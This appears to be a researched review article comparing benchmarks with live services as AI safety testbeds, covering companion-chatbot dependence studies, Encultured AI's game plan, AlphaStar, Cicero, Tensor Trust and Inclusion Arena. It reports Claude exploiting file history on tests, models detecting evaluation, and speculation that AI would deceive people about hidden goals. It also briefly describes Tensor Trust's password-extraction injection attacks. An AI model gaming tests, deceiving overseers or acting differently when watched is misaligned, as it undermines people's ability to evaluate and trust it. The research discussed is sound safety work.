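# Live consumer services and benchmark suites as testbeds for AI safety research

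## What a live testbed is and how it differs from a benchmark suite

AI safety researchers study how AI systems cause harm and how to prevent it, and much of their work is testing. They put a system in a situation, record what it does and judge whether its behaviour was acceptable. They can do this away from the public, with tasks they wrote in advance, or inside a product that people already use.

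A benchmark suite is a fixed collection of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers run on a model (the trained program underneath a chatbot such as ChatGPT) without live users. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines a task as a single test with set inputs and criteria for success. A grader, which can be ordinary code, a person, or a second model with written instructions, scores the result. Many tasks also need an environment for the model to act in, such as a folder of files or a database of flights. A model may write that it has booked a flight, but the grader should check whether the reservation exists in the database. Testers try to start each attempt from a clean environment because earlier attempts can leave behind information that helps the model. Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage this way on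 some internal tests, by reading the file history.

A live testbed is a working service with real users on which researchers can run experiments. To do so, they need back-end access, which is the ability to change what the service does or read its logs from the operator's side. (The phrase appears in a 2022 plan by Encultured AI, a start-up that wanted to open its consumer products to safety researchers.) The requests that real users send to a deployed product, and the product's replies, are called production traffic. An operator can observe this traffic or run an A/B test, which assigns users at random to two versions of the service and compares outcomes. Random assignment matters because people who choose a feature may differ from people who don't, so comparing the two groups could confuse differences between users with the effects of the feature.

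Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to detect that it is being tested, or its stated belief that it is. The term is used in discussing both methods.

### One question, two methods

Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) built *INTIMA*, a benchmark that tests whether a chatbot encourages a distressed user to depend on it, along with related behaviour. They picked 53 detailed accounts from 698 Reddit posts about AI companions and sorted what the users described into about thirty themes, such as grief, loneliness, or preferring the chatbot to people. Three language models then wrote test messages for each theme. The researchers dropped one poor batch, which left 368 prompts. In one of them, the user tells the chatbot "you're the only one who truly understands me".

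Four models, all dating from 2025 or shortly before, each answered every prompt once. A fifth model, Qwen-3, rated each reply as low, medium or high on traits that reinforce companionship (flattery, human-like talk of feelings, attempts to keep the user chatting, suggestions that the AI is better than people) and on traits that maintain a boundary (pointing the user to friends or professionals, refusing to play a person, mentioning its limits as a program). Reinforcing traits were more common than boundary-maintaining ones in all four models, with the largest imbalance in Gemma-3 and the smallest in Phi-4. Claude-4-Sonnet's behavior varied by topic. It was the most likely of the four to insist that it was not a person when users declared love or friendship, but it tied with Gemma-3 as the least likely to set boundaries on prompts about loneliness, grief and similar troubles.

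Researchers have to follow people to observe actual distress or changes in dependence, because this procedure involves neither. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to nine ways of using ChatGPT, which combined text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice with personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. They asked participants to talk to it for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. A questionnaire measured emotional dependence on a scale of 1 to 5, with questions about distress at separation from the chatbot and the feeling of needing it. The team, from MIT and OpenAI, also used automated classifiers to search logs of more than 300,000 messages for signs such as users seeking support.

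In the study, both voice groups ended the month less dependent than the text group, after adjusting for time spent. People who spent longer with the chatbot each day also ended up more dependent. This doesn't establish that heavy use causes dependence, because participants chose how long to use the chatbot, and those prone to dependence may have used it more.

The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so the authors could not rule out the holidays or the season as the cause of a general fall in loneliness. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) included a control group that played word games instead. Over three weeks, loneliness and social health did not differ significantly between the two groups, although the chatbot users reported more desire to connect socially after one week and after two.

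The two methods can give conflicting results. In Fang and colleagues' logs, the text version reminded users of the value of human connection more often than the voice versions did, in about 23% of its messages on average. INTIMA's scheme would count a reply that encourages the user to turn to other people as good boundary-keeping. Yet the text users were more dependent than the voice users. The log analysis was exploratory and text differs from voice in many ways, so this doesn't prove that such reminders fail, but it is a reason not to treat a score on replies as a measurement of how those replies affect users.

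Fang and colleagues ran their trial on a commercial product, but with study participants who were given a daily task. In a full live test, the operator would assign its own customers to test conditions, and those customers would use the product when they liked and for their own reasons.

### From fixed prompts to ordinary customers

Several other setups fall between a file of prompts and an experiment on a company's customers. The table lists six, ordered roughly by how closely they resemble ordinary use of the product.

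| Method | The user's side of the conversation | Who bears the risk | What others can repeat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed prompts | Messages written in advance | Nobody directly | Everything, if the authors publish prompts and grader |
| Simulated users | A second model playing a person | Nobody directly | The procedure, though conversations vary between runs |
| Paid participants | People recruited for a study | Participants, after giving consent | The design, with new people |
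| Replayed conversations | Recorded messages from real users | The recorded users, through their privacy | The method, but not the data unless the company shares it |
| Consenting subscribers | Users who have agreed to experiments | Those users, and bystanders | The design, if the operator grants access |
| Ordinary customers | Users who may not know of the test | Those users, and bystanders | Very little without back-end access |

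A bystander is someone affected by a live test who is neither a user of the service nor a participant, such as a member of a user's family. If a test using either of the first two methods misses a fault, the faulty model reaches the public.

Tests with fixed prompts are the easiest to repeat. Kaffee and colleagues published their prompts and chose a grader that anyone can download, so another group can send the same messages to a new model. But a single prompt and reply cannot show how a conversation develops, so some researchers simulate the user as well. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) contains instructions for playing someone who is emotionally dependent on a chatbot, at rising levels of distress. At the moderate level, the character describes withdrawing from other people as a happy choice and panics when a roommate almost sees the chat. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the safety documentation for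 an August update to ChatGPT, describes similar tests in which the conversation changes with the model's answers and every reply counts towards the score. These tests still measure only what the model writes, because a simulated person has no friendships to lose.

Studies with paid participants can harm those people. For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran two trials with 3,534 adults in all, with ethics approval, informed consent and continuous monitoring of participants' welfare. They used Llama-3.1-70B, whose weights anyone can download, and adjusted its internal activity mathematically to turn its relationship-seeking up or down in small steps. Another team could recruit new people and start from the same model. That is harder with ChatGPT, because OpenAI updated its default model in May,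 June and August 2026.

Replay tests a new model on real conversations without a live user, so it doesn't show how people would have responded to the new replies. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI took recent conversations, removed identifying details, had the new model write a new final reply to each, and labelled the results automatically. OpenAI calls its forecasts for GPT-5.6 "deployment simulation".

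The last two methods both run on a working service, but they differ in what users know and have agreed to. Encultured AI planned to make its users aware of the experiments, which is more than ordinary customers can expect but less than asking each user for permission.

Even with access, others may be unable to repeat a study at this end of the range. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) describe a similar range for tests of what AI agents can do, from single questions to long tasks in real-world settings. They accept that the real-world tests are hard to reproduce. Researchers can afford only a few runs, so chance variation between runs may exceed the difference between two agents. An A/B test with many thousands of users largely avoids that problem, but changes in the surroundings, which they also raise, still affect it.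 A year later, the internet holds different information, and a consumer product will have different users too.

### The trade-off

A benchmark lets researchers control what the model encounters. Other researchers can repeat it, and no user is at risk while it runs. A live test involves real users who have something at stake, and it can run long enough to detect effects that build up over time.

Kirk and colleagues' results show how much time can matter, even among study participants. In the first conversation, people rated relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than models that kept their distance. By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points. Users' sadness when conversations ended grew over time, and grew faster with the relationship-seeking models, though much of the rise came in the last week, when people were about to lose daily access. After four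 weeks, people who had used relationship-seeking models were also more interested in future AI companionship, by about 6 points. They found no such effect a month after a single conversation. A benchmark that stops after one reply, or a study that stops after one session, would have missed most of these changes.

The stakes of real use are harder to reproduce in a study than its duration. Participants in Fang and colleagues' trial used ChatGPT for an average of 5.3 minutes a day, barely more than the required five, and the heaviest user averaged about 28 minutes. Most had full lives and little dependence on the chatbot at the start (an average of 1.45 out of 5 after the first week). The question is mainly about people who choose to spend whole evenings with a chatbot, and a live service already has such users.

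Sensitive conversations make up a very small share of a live service's traffic, which is one of the better arguments for benchmarks. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.03% of messages showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. To find 1,000 such messages, a researcher would have to search more than three million, using a detector that also flags many harmless ones. So OpenAI measured an update to its GPT-5 model on both a test set and production traffic. On the test set of more than 1,000 difficult conversations, the share of acceptable replies rose from about 50% to 97%. In production traffic, OpenAI estimated that unacceptable replies fell by about 80%.

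Both figures show an improvement, but they differ in size. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the test score rose from 0.507 to 0.976, a 95% fall in failures. Some of the difference is probably because OpenAI built the test set around conversations that its existing models handled badly, where a new model has more room to improve than on ordinary traffic. OpenAI warns that error rates on the set do not represent average use.

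Benchmarks are also faster and safer than live tests. Anthropic notes that an A/B test takes days or weeks to give a clear answer and covers only changes the company has deployed. It adds that with production monitoring, problems reach users before the company knows about them. It also warns that automated tests can create false confidence if they don't match how people use the product.

The two methods sometimes disagree. For the August 2026 update, OpenAI used its simulated users to test the new GPT-5.6 Sol model and the ChatGPT model it was to replace. The share of acceptable replies about self-harm fell significantly, from 0.967 to 0.901. The score for emotional reliance fell from 0.989 to 0.961, which was not statistically significant. Yet in "online experimentation" OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable replies on either subject, and it said it would investigate the disparity. Perhaps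 the simulated users press harder than real people do, or the online experiment contained too few dangerous conversations to reveal a change. OpenAI gives no sample size for the online result, so outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right.

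## Encultured AI's plan to use a video game for safety experiments

In August 2022, three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Andrew Critch and Nick Hay published three blog posts about Encultured AI, a company they had founded to give safety researchers a live testbed. Critch is a mathematician who also works on AI safety at the University of California, Berkeley. The company planned to build a video game in which researchers would place experimental AI systems among the players.

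In the first post, Encultured AI described a platform with virtual environments, tasks for AI systems to perform in them, and tools for building more of both. The platform would also provide back-end access to the company's consumer products. Critch and Hay expected to run experiments themselves at first and to bring in more outside researchers over the following decade. Users would know about the experiments, but the founders didn't say how much users would learn about any particular one.

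They also expected the research to pay for itself, because people value products that are truthful and responsive to their wishes. That seems right for experiments that improve the product, but less obvious for those that expose paying customers to a badly behaved AI, as safety tests sometimes must.

### The benchmarks they wanted

Critch and Hay planned to support work other safety researchers were already doing, such as making AI systems truthful or teaching them what people prefer. More unusually, they were also interested in subjects they thought the field had almost entirely missed.

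One was how an AI should look after a living creature. Theorists often model the person an AI helps as an abstract agent with a goal. Real people have soft, easily injured bodies, and they can be healthy or unhealthy at several levels at once, from their cells to their families and communities. An AI could help at one level and do harm at another, for example by entertaining a lonely person so well that they stop seeing friends. Critch and Hay wanted benchmarks in which an AI has to help at more than one level.

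They also wanted to test whether an AI respects boundaries, which could be anything from a cell membrane or a person's skin to a house, a national border or a taboo subject. Safety researchers often try to make an AI minimise its side effects, the unintended changes it causes while doing its job. But almost every action changes something, so the AI needs a way to tell which changes matter, and boundaries offer one. In a game, an AI might be free to dig up open ground but not to walk into a player's house uninvited.

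How an AI treats game creatures indicates how it would treat people only if the same principles apply to both. Critch and Hay believed that they do, and that some are simple enough to carry over between species. They cited the biologist Michael Levin's finding that opening the channels between neighbouring cells can make genetically cancerous cells behave normally again, and Jaak Panksepp's work on emotions that mammals share. This evidence is suggestive, but far from enough to show that an AI which respects a simulated animal's territory will respect a person's.

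The last gap was culture. People pick up their local language and customs, and many of their values, from those around them, whereas cats use roughly the same body language everywhere. Critch and Hay wanted researchers to test AI systems in simplified human-like cultures, and warned that an AI might change a culture by taking part in it. A fixed set of questions can't capture that effect, because the right answers may shift as the AI interacts with people.

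Researchers could run some of these tests with simulated creatures alone, but Encultured AI argued in the second post that testing whether an AI can align its values with another agent's is especially interesting when that agent is human. The founders first thought of paying people to take part. They wanted the work to be pleasant enough that it wouldn't make anyone's life worse or cost too much in wages, which led them to ask whether they could offer something people would want anyway.

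### Why they chose a game

Encultured AI considered six kinds of service and judged each by four criteria. One was whether the company could follow its market incentives and still serve its original goals. Another, on geopolitics, was whether one powerful country would be alarmed by another's progress in the area.

| Service | Can the company grow safely? | Good source of training data? | Geopolitically stabilising? | Allows tests of physical assistance? |
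| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agriculture | Perhaps | Weak | Yes | Yes |
| Social media | Perhaps | Good | Not really | No |
| Education | With more difficulty | Good | Not really | No |
| Therapy or coaching | Perhaps | Difficult because of privacy | Unclear | No |
| Healthcare | Yes | Difficult because of privacy | Yes | Yes |
| Video games | Yes | Good | Potentially | Yes, in simulated form |

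The founders nearly chose healthcare instead of a video game. Healthcare deals directly with people's bodies, and a company making prosthetics, for example, would face many of the problems they wanted to study. The bureaucracy around medical privacy put them off. Agriculture had too few users to teach an AI much about human values. In education, parents and governments pay while children and students use the product, so a company could grow without serving its users well. The founders also worried that one state might see another's progress in AI teaching as a tool for propaganda.

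Video games were the only option without a clear drawback. They attract many people and can contain simulated bodies, and players pay for what they enjoy.

The table records the founders' judgement, and they gave no data for it. The last column also reflects their research interests. It counts against every service built mainly on conversation, yet much of the later research on live products, including the ChatGPT trial by Fang and colleagues, has used such services. A team that cared most about emotional dependence or persuasion would have had little reason to require a simulated body.

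### Fun as a safety test

In the third post, Encultured AI announced the game and proposed using it to test AIs. If a new AI joined and ruined the fun for everyone, by destroying what players had built or changing the game's culture in ways they disliked, Critch and Hay would conclude that it probably shouldn't operate autonomously in the real world either. If the game became popular enough, they hoped to challenge the leading AI companies to build AIs that play in ways people would endorse.

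The argument is more convincing when an AI fails than when it passes. An AI that can't share a game with people without ruining it has shown a defect in a place where the damage is small. An AI that players enjoy may just be charming, or may not yet have had anything to gain by harming them. But some failures would be harmless, since a very strong opponent can spoil a game for everyone it beats without being dangerous anywhere else.

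Measuring the effect would also be harder than in an ordinary A/B test. Players in a shared world affect one another, so if researchers assigned a disruptive AI to half of them, the other half would soon notice the damage. Researchers would have to run separate copies of the world and randomly choose which ones received the AI. With only a few copies, a quarrel among players in one could look like an effect of the AI. Critch and Hay didn't discuss this in the posts.

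Encultured AI committed to favouring cooperation over violence in its game and to keeping the game open to experiments however the product developed.

### Objections from readers

Readers raised most of the serious problems in comments under the posts. One argued that once an AI realises it is in a game, there is basically no reason to expect it to behave the same way in reality. The same reader argued that any AI of human ability would find out that it was in a game, because members of the public would make no effort to hide this from it.

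Evaluation awareness is also a problem for benchmark suites, so the objection doesn't favour them over a game. The test's design also partly answers the objection, because Critch and Hay mainly wanted to learn from failure, and an AI that misbehaves even when it knows people are watching has failed under easy conditions. But games can permit behaviour that would be wrong elsewhere. People can lie in poker and still be honest at work, and an AI might draw the same distinction.

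A reader of Encultured AI's first post gave the project a 90% chance of failing, though perhaps in a useful way. The reader expected advanced AI systems to acquire goals their developers hadn't intended and to deceive people about them, in which case good behaviour in a game would prove little. But the founders didn't plan to rely on behaviour alone. They also wanted to host interpretability research, which examines what a model computes internally. Researchers could then compare an AI's apparent friendliness with what was happening inside it, as far as their tools allowed.

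Other readers doubted the company's incentives. Encultured AI had said that a games company can be "extremely well-aligned" with giving its users a good experience. A commenter replied that such companies have reason to make games as addictive as they can without provoking a backlash. Players sometimes pay for things they later regret, so revenue is a poor measure of whether a game is good for them. The founders wanted people to "end up endorsing" how an AI played, which suggests a better measure. A researcher could ask players some weeks later whether they were glad of the time they had spent. The company would still have to act on the answers, even when doing so reduced sales.

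The commenter who raised the problem of AI systems recognising the game also worried that an AI of roughly top human ability could trick members of the public more easily than it could trick experts. Restricting the game to a few experts would be safer but would produce too little data. Another commenter proposed letting the public meet only well-vetted models, under careful surveillance, and testing new ones in special high-security settings. That is sensible, but it gives up much of the original idea, because Critch and Hay wanted players to screen "experimental new AI".

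The most practical objection was that making a successful game is very hard. One commenter, who had been part of several failed game projects, put the chance at about 80% that the founders would be shocked by the difficulty and give up within a year. The commenter also complained that the company had said a lot about its AI and almost nothing about what players would do. Others replied that the team included Brandon Reinhart, a professional developer since 1998 who had spent 12 years at Valve working on games such as *Dota 2*. The commenter partly conceded but still wanted to know what the game was.

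Even an experienced team might struggle to make a game that is both fun and useful for research. Horswill's *Postmortem* describes his experimental game *MKULTRA*, which relied heavily on AI characters. The game was interesting to watch when he demonstrated it, but it frustrated players who didn't already understand how it worked internally.

Several readers proposed using a game that already had players. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of Encultured AI's announcement suggested *Minecraft* or *Terraria*, which are easy to modify, because a new game could fail for mundane reasons even if the AI worked well. Researchers who use an existing game give up some control over its design and what they can log, but they get an existing population of players, and AI companies had already used one this way.

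### AI systems in games with real players

*StarCraft II* is a strategy game in which players gather resources, build an army and try to destroy their opponent. In December 2018, AlphaStar, a system built by Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, beat two professionals in private matches. Scientific American reported that critics thought this unfair because AlphaStar acted with superhuman speed and precision. In a live match the following month, one of the professionals beat a version with a more restricted view of the map. According to AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, he exploited its failure to manage its units sensibly.

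In July 2019 StarCraft II's publisher, Blizzard Entertainment, announced in *DeepMind Research on Ladder* that experimental versions of DeepMind's AlphaStar would play a small number of games on the European competitive ladder, the ranking system for ordinary online matches. Players could volunteer by clicking a button and withdraw at any time. Volunteers would not know which opponent was the AI. Blizzard said this was to keep each match as close as possible to a normal one, as quoted in PC Gamer's *The StarCraft 2 AI that kicked ass in January*. DeepMind also limited how quickly AlphaStar could act and let it see only the part of the map within a camera-like view.

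Ganti's *StarCraft II Players Can Now Play Against DeepMind's AlphaStar AI* explains that a win or loss against AlphaStar changed a player's rating like any other result. Players therefore had their usual reason to play well.

AlphaStar reached the game's top rank, Grandmaster, with all three races. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, published in *Nature*, places the system above 99.8% of officially ranked players. The Register (2019) put the number of players in the European competition at about 90,000 and reported that AlphaStar ranked in the top 16% at the earliest of three training stages, the top 0.5% at the middle one and, on average, the top 0.15% at the final one. DeepMind (2019) released recordings of all the games, so outsiders could study how AlphaStar had played even though they couldn't repeat the experiment.

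The blind matches were a careful test of skill, but they have a weakness as a model for safety testing because anonymity kept opponents from preparing for the AI in particular. The professional who won in January knew he was playing an AI and looked for a flaw. Blind matches show how a system performs in ordinary play and are less likely to expose failures that only a determined opponent would find. A ladder rating also doesn't measure whether anyone enjoyed the game, which was the outcome Critch and Hay cared about.

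Meta's Cicero system came closer to their interests because it had to talk to people. It played *Diplomacy*, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private, move simultaneously, and don't have to keep their promises. Meta's November 2022 paper in *Science* covers 40 games against 82 people in an anonymous online league. Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game. The website told its users that it took part in AI research, but the players in these games didn't learn that they had faced Cicero until the study ended.

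The score measures success at *Diplomacy*, which a player can achieve by honest cooperation or by well-timed betrayal. A researcher would have to compare Cicero's messages with its moves to find out which of these it relied on. Researchers would likewise have to examine the AI's behavior in Encultured AI's game, because a count of happy players wouldn't show how the AI had pleased them.

*Tensor Trust* (2023) used a game that the researchers built themselves, in which players attack an AI. Each player protects a pretend bank account by writing instructions for a language model, which should open the account only to someone who gives the right password. Players try to break into each other's accounts with messages meant to trick the model into opening them or revealing the password. The researchers published the more than 100,000 attacks the game produced and used some of them to build benchmarks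 of how well models resist this kind of manipulation.

This is probably the best evidence that part of Encultured AI's idea can work. A game built for research attracted players, and their play produced new benchmarks, which is what Critch and Hay had hoped for from their own game. But this game was far simpler than a shared virtual world. It also rewarded players for finding the failures that the researchers wanted to collect, so there was little conflict between fun and research. That would be harder to arrange in a test of whether an AI takes good care of people, because players would have to live alongside the AI for some time and have something to lose.

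More recently, Google DeepMind has backed the studio behind *EVE Online*, a space game in which thousands of players share one world, according to a headline on the website that carried Ganti's article. The studio now calls itself Fenris Creations. The game could suit experiments on culture and cooperation, but backing the studio doesn't by itself give DeepMind permission to experiment on players.

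### The move to healthcare

Encultured AI later moved from games to healthcare, the field it had nearly chosen in 2022. The Org, a website of professional profiles, lists Critch as chief executive of HealthcareAgents from January 2024, about 17 months after the game was announced. Encultured AI's *Client waitlist form for patients & clinicians interested in AI-assisted healthcare* offers help for patients and support for clinicians under several trial brand names and lists Encultured as the parent company.

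In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, Critch (2024) explained the change as part of a longer search for ways to reduce the danger from AI. He had worked on theory and then on "video game environments tailored to include caretaking relationships", and was now working on healthcare in the real economy. He worried most that, even if people keep control of the first very advanced AI systems, industries that serve machines could gradually displace those that serve humans. He put the chance of human extinction by this route at 50%, on top of 35% for an early loss of control. Both figures are personal estimates that he didn't derive from a model. He wanted to strengthen businesses that depend on people being alive and well, and he thought healthcare was the best of them.

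In 2022 Critch and Hay thought games could be geopolitically stabilising. By 2024 Critch thought entertainment was less stabilising than healthcare, because a rival country might fear entertainment as propaganda. He still saw healthcare as a good place to study alignment, since an AI that cares for patients has to respect their autonomy and obtain their informed consent.

The new business is a different kind of testbed, if it is one at all. Critch told a reader that patients can hire the company to gather their medical records, research a health question and prepare them for a doctor's appointment. The company doesn't train AI on their sensitive data, and patients can have their data deleted. This policy deals with the privacy problem that counted against healthcare in 2022, but it gives up the training data that made a consumer service attractive. Critch didn't mention giving outside researchers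 access to the service in his essay.

He also runs theMultiplicity.ai, a chat service. G2's *theMultiplicity.ai* describes it as putting one question to models from several companies and showing where their answers agree. The service has real users and several AI systems in one place, but its listing presents it as a tool for getting answers and doesn't mention safety experiments.

Critch and Hay don't appear to have published a post-mortem of the game. About two years after the announcement, a reader commented on Encultured AI's post to ask Critch for one, and to ask whether another team should take up the idea or even the company's prototypes. Nobody had answered by July 2026. LessWrong's page for posts about the company, *Encultured AI (org)*, still listed only the three posts and an appendix about three years after they appeared. Critch's later writing on the forum, up to February 2025,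 doesn't include a post-mortem either. In his essay, Critch explains why he came to prefer healthcare, but not how far the game got or whether any AI system interacted with a player in it. Without those details, another team can't tell whether the difficulty was making a game people wanted to play or using one to test AI.

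## How researchers' models reach the users of a live service

Encultured AI planned to build a product, attract users and then give researchers access. Other groups have taken shorter routes. Some connected outside models to apps and websites that already had users, and one started a daily email newsletter, which is much easier to make than a video game. They all needed a way for an experimental system to answer a real person's request without breaking the product, and a way to record what the person did next.

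### One request through Inclusion Arena

*Inclusion Arena* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a platform that ranks language models by the choices people make while using ordinary apps. The results draw on Joyland, an app for conversations with AI characters, and T-Box, an app that provides AI agents for practical everyday tasks.

Joyland occasionally starts a "battle" when a user sends a message partway through a chat. Several models answer the message, and the user picks a winner. The platform starts battles at random, so users can't choose when one happens.

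The app, part of what the team calls the app pool, sends the platform the new message, the conversation so far and the app's system prompt (standing instructions that might tell a model which character to play). These go to the management layer, which controls what happens to each request. A sampling program there picks two or three models from the model centre, a register of all available models. The platform hosts some of these models, and outside companies host the others. Operators can switch off or block any of them.

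The execution layer then sends the conversation to all the chosen models at once and combines their replies into one stream for the app. It also handles delays and failures. If a model's connection is down, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Max answers instead. The user sees the replies without the models' names and chooses one.

That choice goes back to the management layer, which turns it into pairwise comparisons between models' answers to the same request. If the user picks model A's reply over those of B and C, the platform records that A beat B and that A beat C, but nothing about how B compares with C. Apps can also collect likes and dislikes, which the platform converts into pairwise comparisons.

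The platform strips out personal details and keeps only data that users have authorised it to use. An evaluator program then scores the models, and the scores influence which models the sampler picks next.

Wang and colleagues also filter out comparisons they consider invalid, including those with garbled or empty replies and those in which a model refuses to help. The refusals may be the most interesting cases in the data for a safety researcher. If one model declines to encourage a user's dangerous plan and another goes along with it, the researchers discard the comparison, so the ranking doesn't reflect whether a model refuses when it should or refuses too often.

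The filtered data contain 501,003 comparisons among 49 models, from 46,611 active users. About 98% of the comparisons come from one app. It is unnamed in the data tables but is almost certainly Joyland, because its conversations averaged about nine turns, compared with two in the other app. The ranking therefore mostly reflects which models people like to chat with in character. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a model may win in one app and lose in another, and they planned separate rankings for each.

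### Turning choices into scores

To produce a ranking, Inclusion Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that gives each competitor a single score. If model A has score *a* and model B has score *b*, the chance that a user prefers A is:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a) / 400))

A model's chance of being preferred depends only on the gap between the two scores. If the scores are equal, each model has a 50% chance. If A is 100 points ahead, the power of ten is 10^(−0.25), or about 0.56, and A's chance is 1/1.56, or 64%. A 200-point lead gives 76%, and a 400-point lead gives 91%. The 400 in the formula is a convention borrowed from the Elo system for rating chess players.

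The platform calculates the scores by finding the set that would make users' recorded choices most probable. Suppose users preferred A to B in 64 of 100 comparisons, and B to C in 64 of 100. The best-fitting scores put A 100 points above B and B 100 points above C. The Bradley-Terry model then predicts that users would prefer A to C about 76% of the time, even if nobody has compared them. The order of the comparisons doesn't affect the scores because the calculation uses all of them together, whereas Elo ratings change after each game and so depend on the order of the games.

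This method assumes that the models can be ranked from worst to best. If users preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A, no set of scores would fit. Wang and colleagues looked for such cycles and found that their data fitted a single ranking better than data from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors ask their own questions and vote between two anonymous models. They attribute this to the realism of their users' requests. Another possible reason is that nearly all their data come from one kind of conversation, in which people may agree more about what makes a good reply.

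The scores are also purely relative. If every model on the platform became worse by the same amount, the ranking and the gaps between scores would stay the same.

### Choosing which models to compare

With 49 models there are 1,176 possible pairs, but comparing many of these pairs would provide little information, because users would nearly always prefer a very good model to a very bad one.

The platform finds a new model's approximate position through placement matches, starting against the model in the middle of the ranking. The next opponent is the middle model of the upper half if the new model wins more often than it loses, or of the lower half if it loses more often. Each round halves the range, so placing a model among 40 others takes about five rounds. The search stops early if the new model wins about half its battles against an opponent, since the two are then probably about equally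 good.

After that, the platform uses proximity sampling, which mostly pairs models whose scores are within a set distance of each other. Among those pairs, it favours the ones it has compared least. Pairing models with close scores is efficient because the information a comparison gives about the gap between two models is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance that the first one wins. This value is 0.25 for evenly matched models and about 0.08 for models 400 points apart, so it would take roughly three comparisons at that distance to get as much information as one between evenly matched models.

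The maximum distance between paired models' scores can't be too small, however. The platform can work out how far apart the best and worst models are without comparing them directly, but only if a chain of comparisons through the models between them connects the two. In a simulation of 100 invented models with scores between 400 and 1,400, Wang and colleagues recovered the true scores most accurately with a limit of around 150 points. The advantage was less clear when they repeated the test with real votes from Chatbot Arena. Narrow limits did worse than the website's own way of choosing pairs, and proximity sampling matched it only at a limit of about 250.

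This is an efficient way to rank models, but it could hinder a safety experiment. A researcher might want to compare a cautious model with a reckless one that users like much more. Their scores could be too far apart for the platform to pair them often. The researcher would need a sampler that assigns models according to the question under study, regardless of earlier users' preferences.

### NewsREEL and living labs

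Outside researchers were experimenting on live services well before chatbots became popular. In a living lab, a company lets researchers' systems serve its real users. *Evaluation-as-a-Service* (Hanbury, Müller and colleagues, 2018) describes NewsREEL as the first living lab for evaluating systems that find information. The company was plista, a German business that recommended articles to readers of news websites. On some of those websites, it let researchers' recommenders, programs that choose which items to show each person, select the articles.

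When a reader opened an article, the website requested recommendations from plista. The company's platform forwarded the request to a server chosen at random from those run by the competing teams. The request identified the reader's session and the article on screen, and included keywords and browser settings. The team's server sent back a ranked list of other articles from the same publisher, the website displayed them, and the platform recorded any clicks. Teams also received a constant stream of messages about new articles and readers' visits, so that their recommenders could keep up with the news.

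All this had to happen while the page loaded. Kille, Lommatzsch and colleagues (2016), in *Overview of NewsREEL’16*, ran identical recommenders in two places to measure how distance affected response time. The one on the local network responded in 166 milliseconds on average, and the one outside it in 428. To reduce this disadvantage, plista let teams run their programs in its data centre. A recommender that was often late or returned invalid articles received fewer requests, so a good but slow one might reach hardly any readers.

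Twenty-one teams entered 73 algorithms in 2016. Over three weeks, between 0.5% and 1.0% of the requests each algorithm answered led to a click. According to BCS IRSG's *Benchmarking News Recommendations*, the organisers' very simple baseline in these contests recommended whatever other readers had opened most recently.

Kille and colleagues also ran an A/A test, an A/B test in which both groups get the same system. Any difference between the groups must come from chance or unequal treatment by the platform. In 2015, the two copies had click rates of 0.96% and 0.92%. In 2016, with more than four times as many requests, the rates were 0.83% and 0.90%. The team called these differences small and found no evidence that the platform was unfair.

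If every request were independent, a gap as large as the one in 2016 would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times. But requests to a news website aren't independent, since one reader can make several and a big story can bring in thousands of readers at once. The two copies also served largely different readers and articles in 2015. This may well explain the 2016 gap too, but the team checked for unequal treatment using the 2015 logs, so some undetected bias remains possible. A researcher who got the 2016 figures from two different algorithms would probably have declared one of them better.

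Teams had few ways to investigate such problems. The platform didn't directly show them which of their recommendations readers had clicked, so they had to match recommendations to clicks in the logs, which was laborious and introduced further errors. Kille and colleagues point out that the service existed mainly for its readers and secondarily for research.

The organisers also published a recording of about 100 million messages from July and August 2014, so anyone could test a recommender offline. In these tests, a recommendation counted as correct if the reader opened that article within the next five minutes, however they found it. Replaying the recording made experiments repeatable, but no reader saw the new recommendations.

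Hanbury and colleagues describe a related project for search engines in which researchers avoided the need for speed by ranking the results for common searches in advance and uploading their lists. The company then mixed each list with its own results and recorded which ones users clicked. Mixing also gives users some protection from a bad experimental system, because they still see the usual results too. Such mixing would be difficult in a chatbot, where the user normally reads a single reply.

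Living labs can be open to everyone and still attract few researchers. Mr. DLib, which supplied recommendations to users of the reference manager JabRef, accepted any outside recommender that met its technical requirements, but it had one research partner, according to *Online Evaluations for Everyone* (2018). Living labs can also close when the arrangement supporting them ends. NewsREEL's live contest began in 2014 and ended in 2017, according to *POPROX Brings Recommender-Systems Experiments Out of the Offline Lab*, although offline tests continued elsewhere.

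### POPROX, a newsletter built for experiments

POPROX is meant to provide this kind of access over the long term. A group of American universities built it with public money, and it has sent subscribers a personalised daily newsletter of Associated Press stories since January 2025. Subscribers agree to take part in research when they join, so researchers don't have to find participants or persuade a company to let them study its customers.

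*Conducting Recommender Systems User Studies Using POPROX* (Burke, Konstan and Ekstrand, 2024) describes how an experiment on POPROX proceeds. The researchers first discuss with the platform's team whether their idea suits a newsletter. They then settle the design, get approval from their own institution's ethics board and test their code. Once the experiment goes live, some subscribers receive newsletters from the experimental recommender, which runs on the researchers' own computing resources. The researchers receive the data at the end. Using email makes the engineering easier because the recommender doesn't have to respond while someone waits for a page to load.

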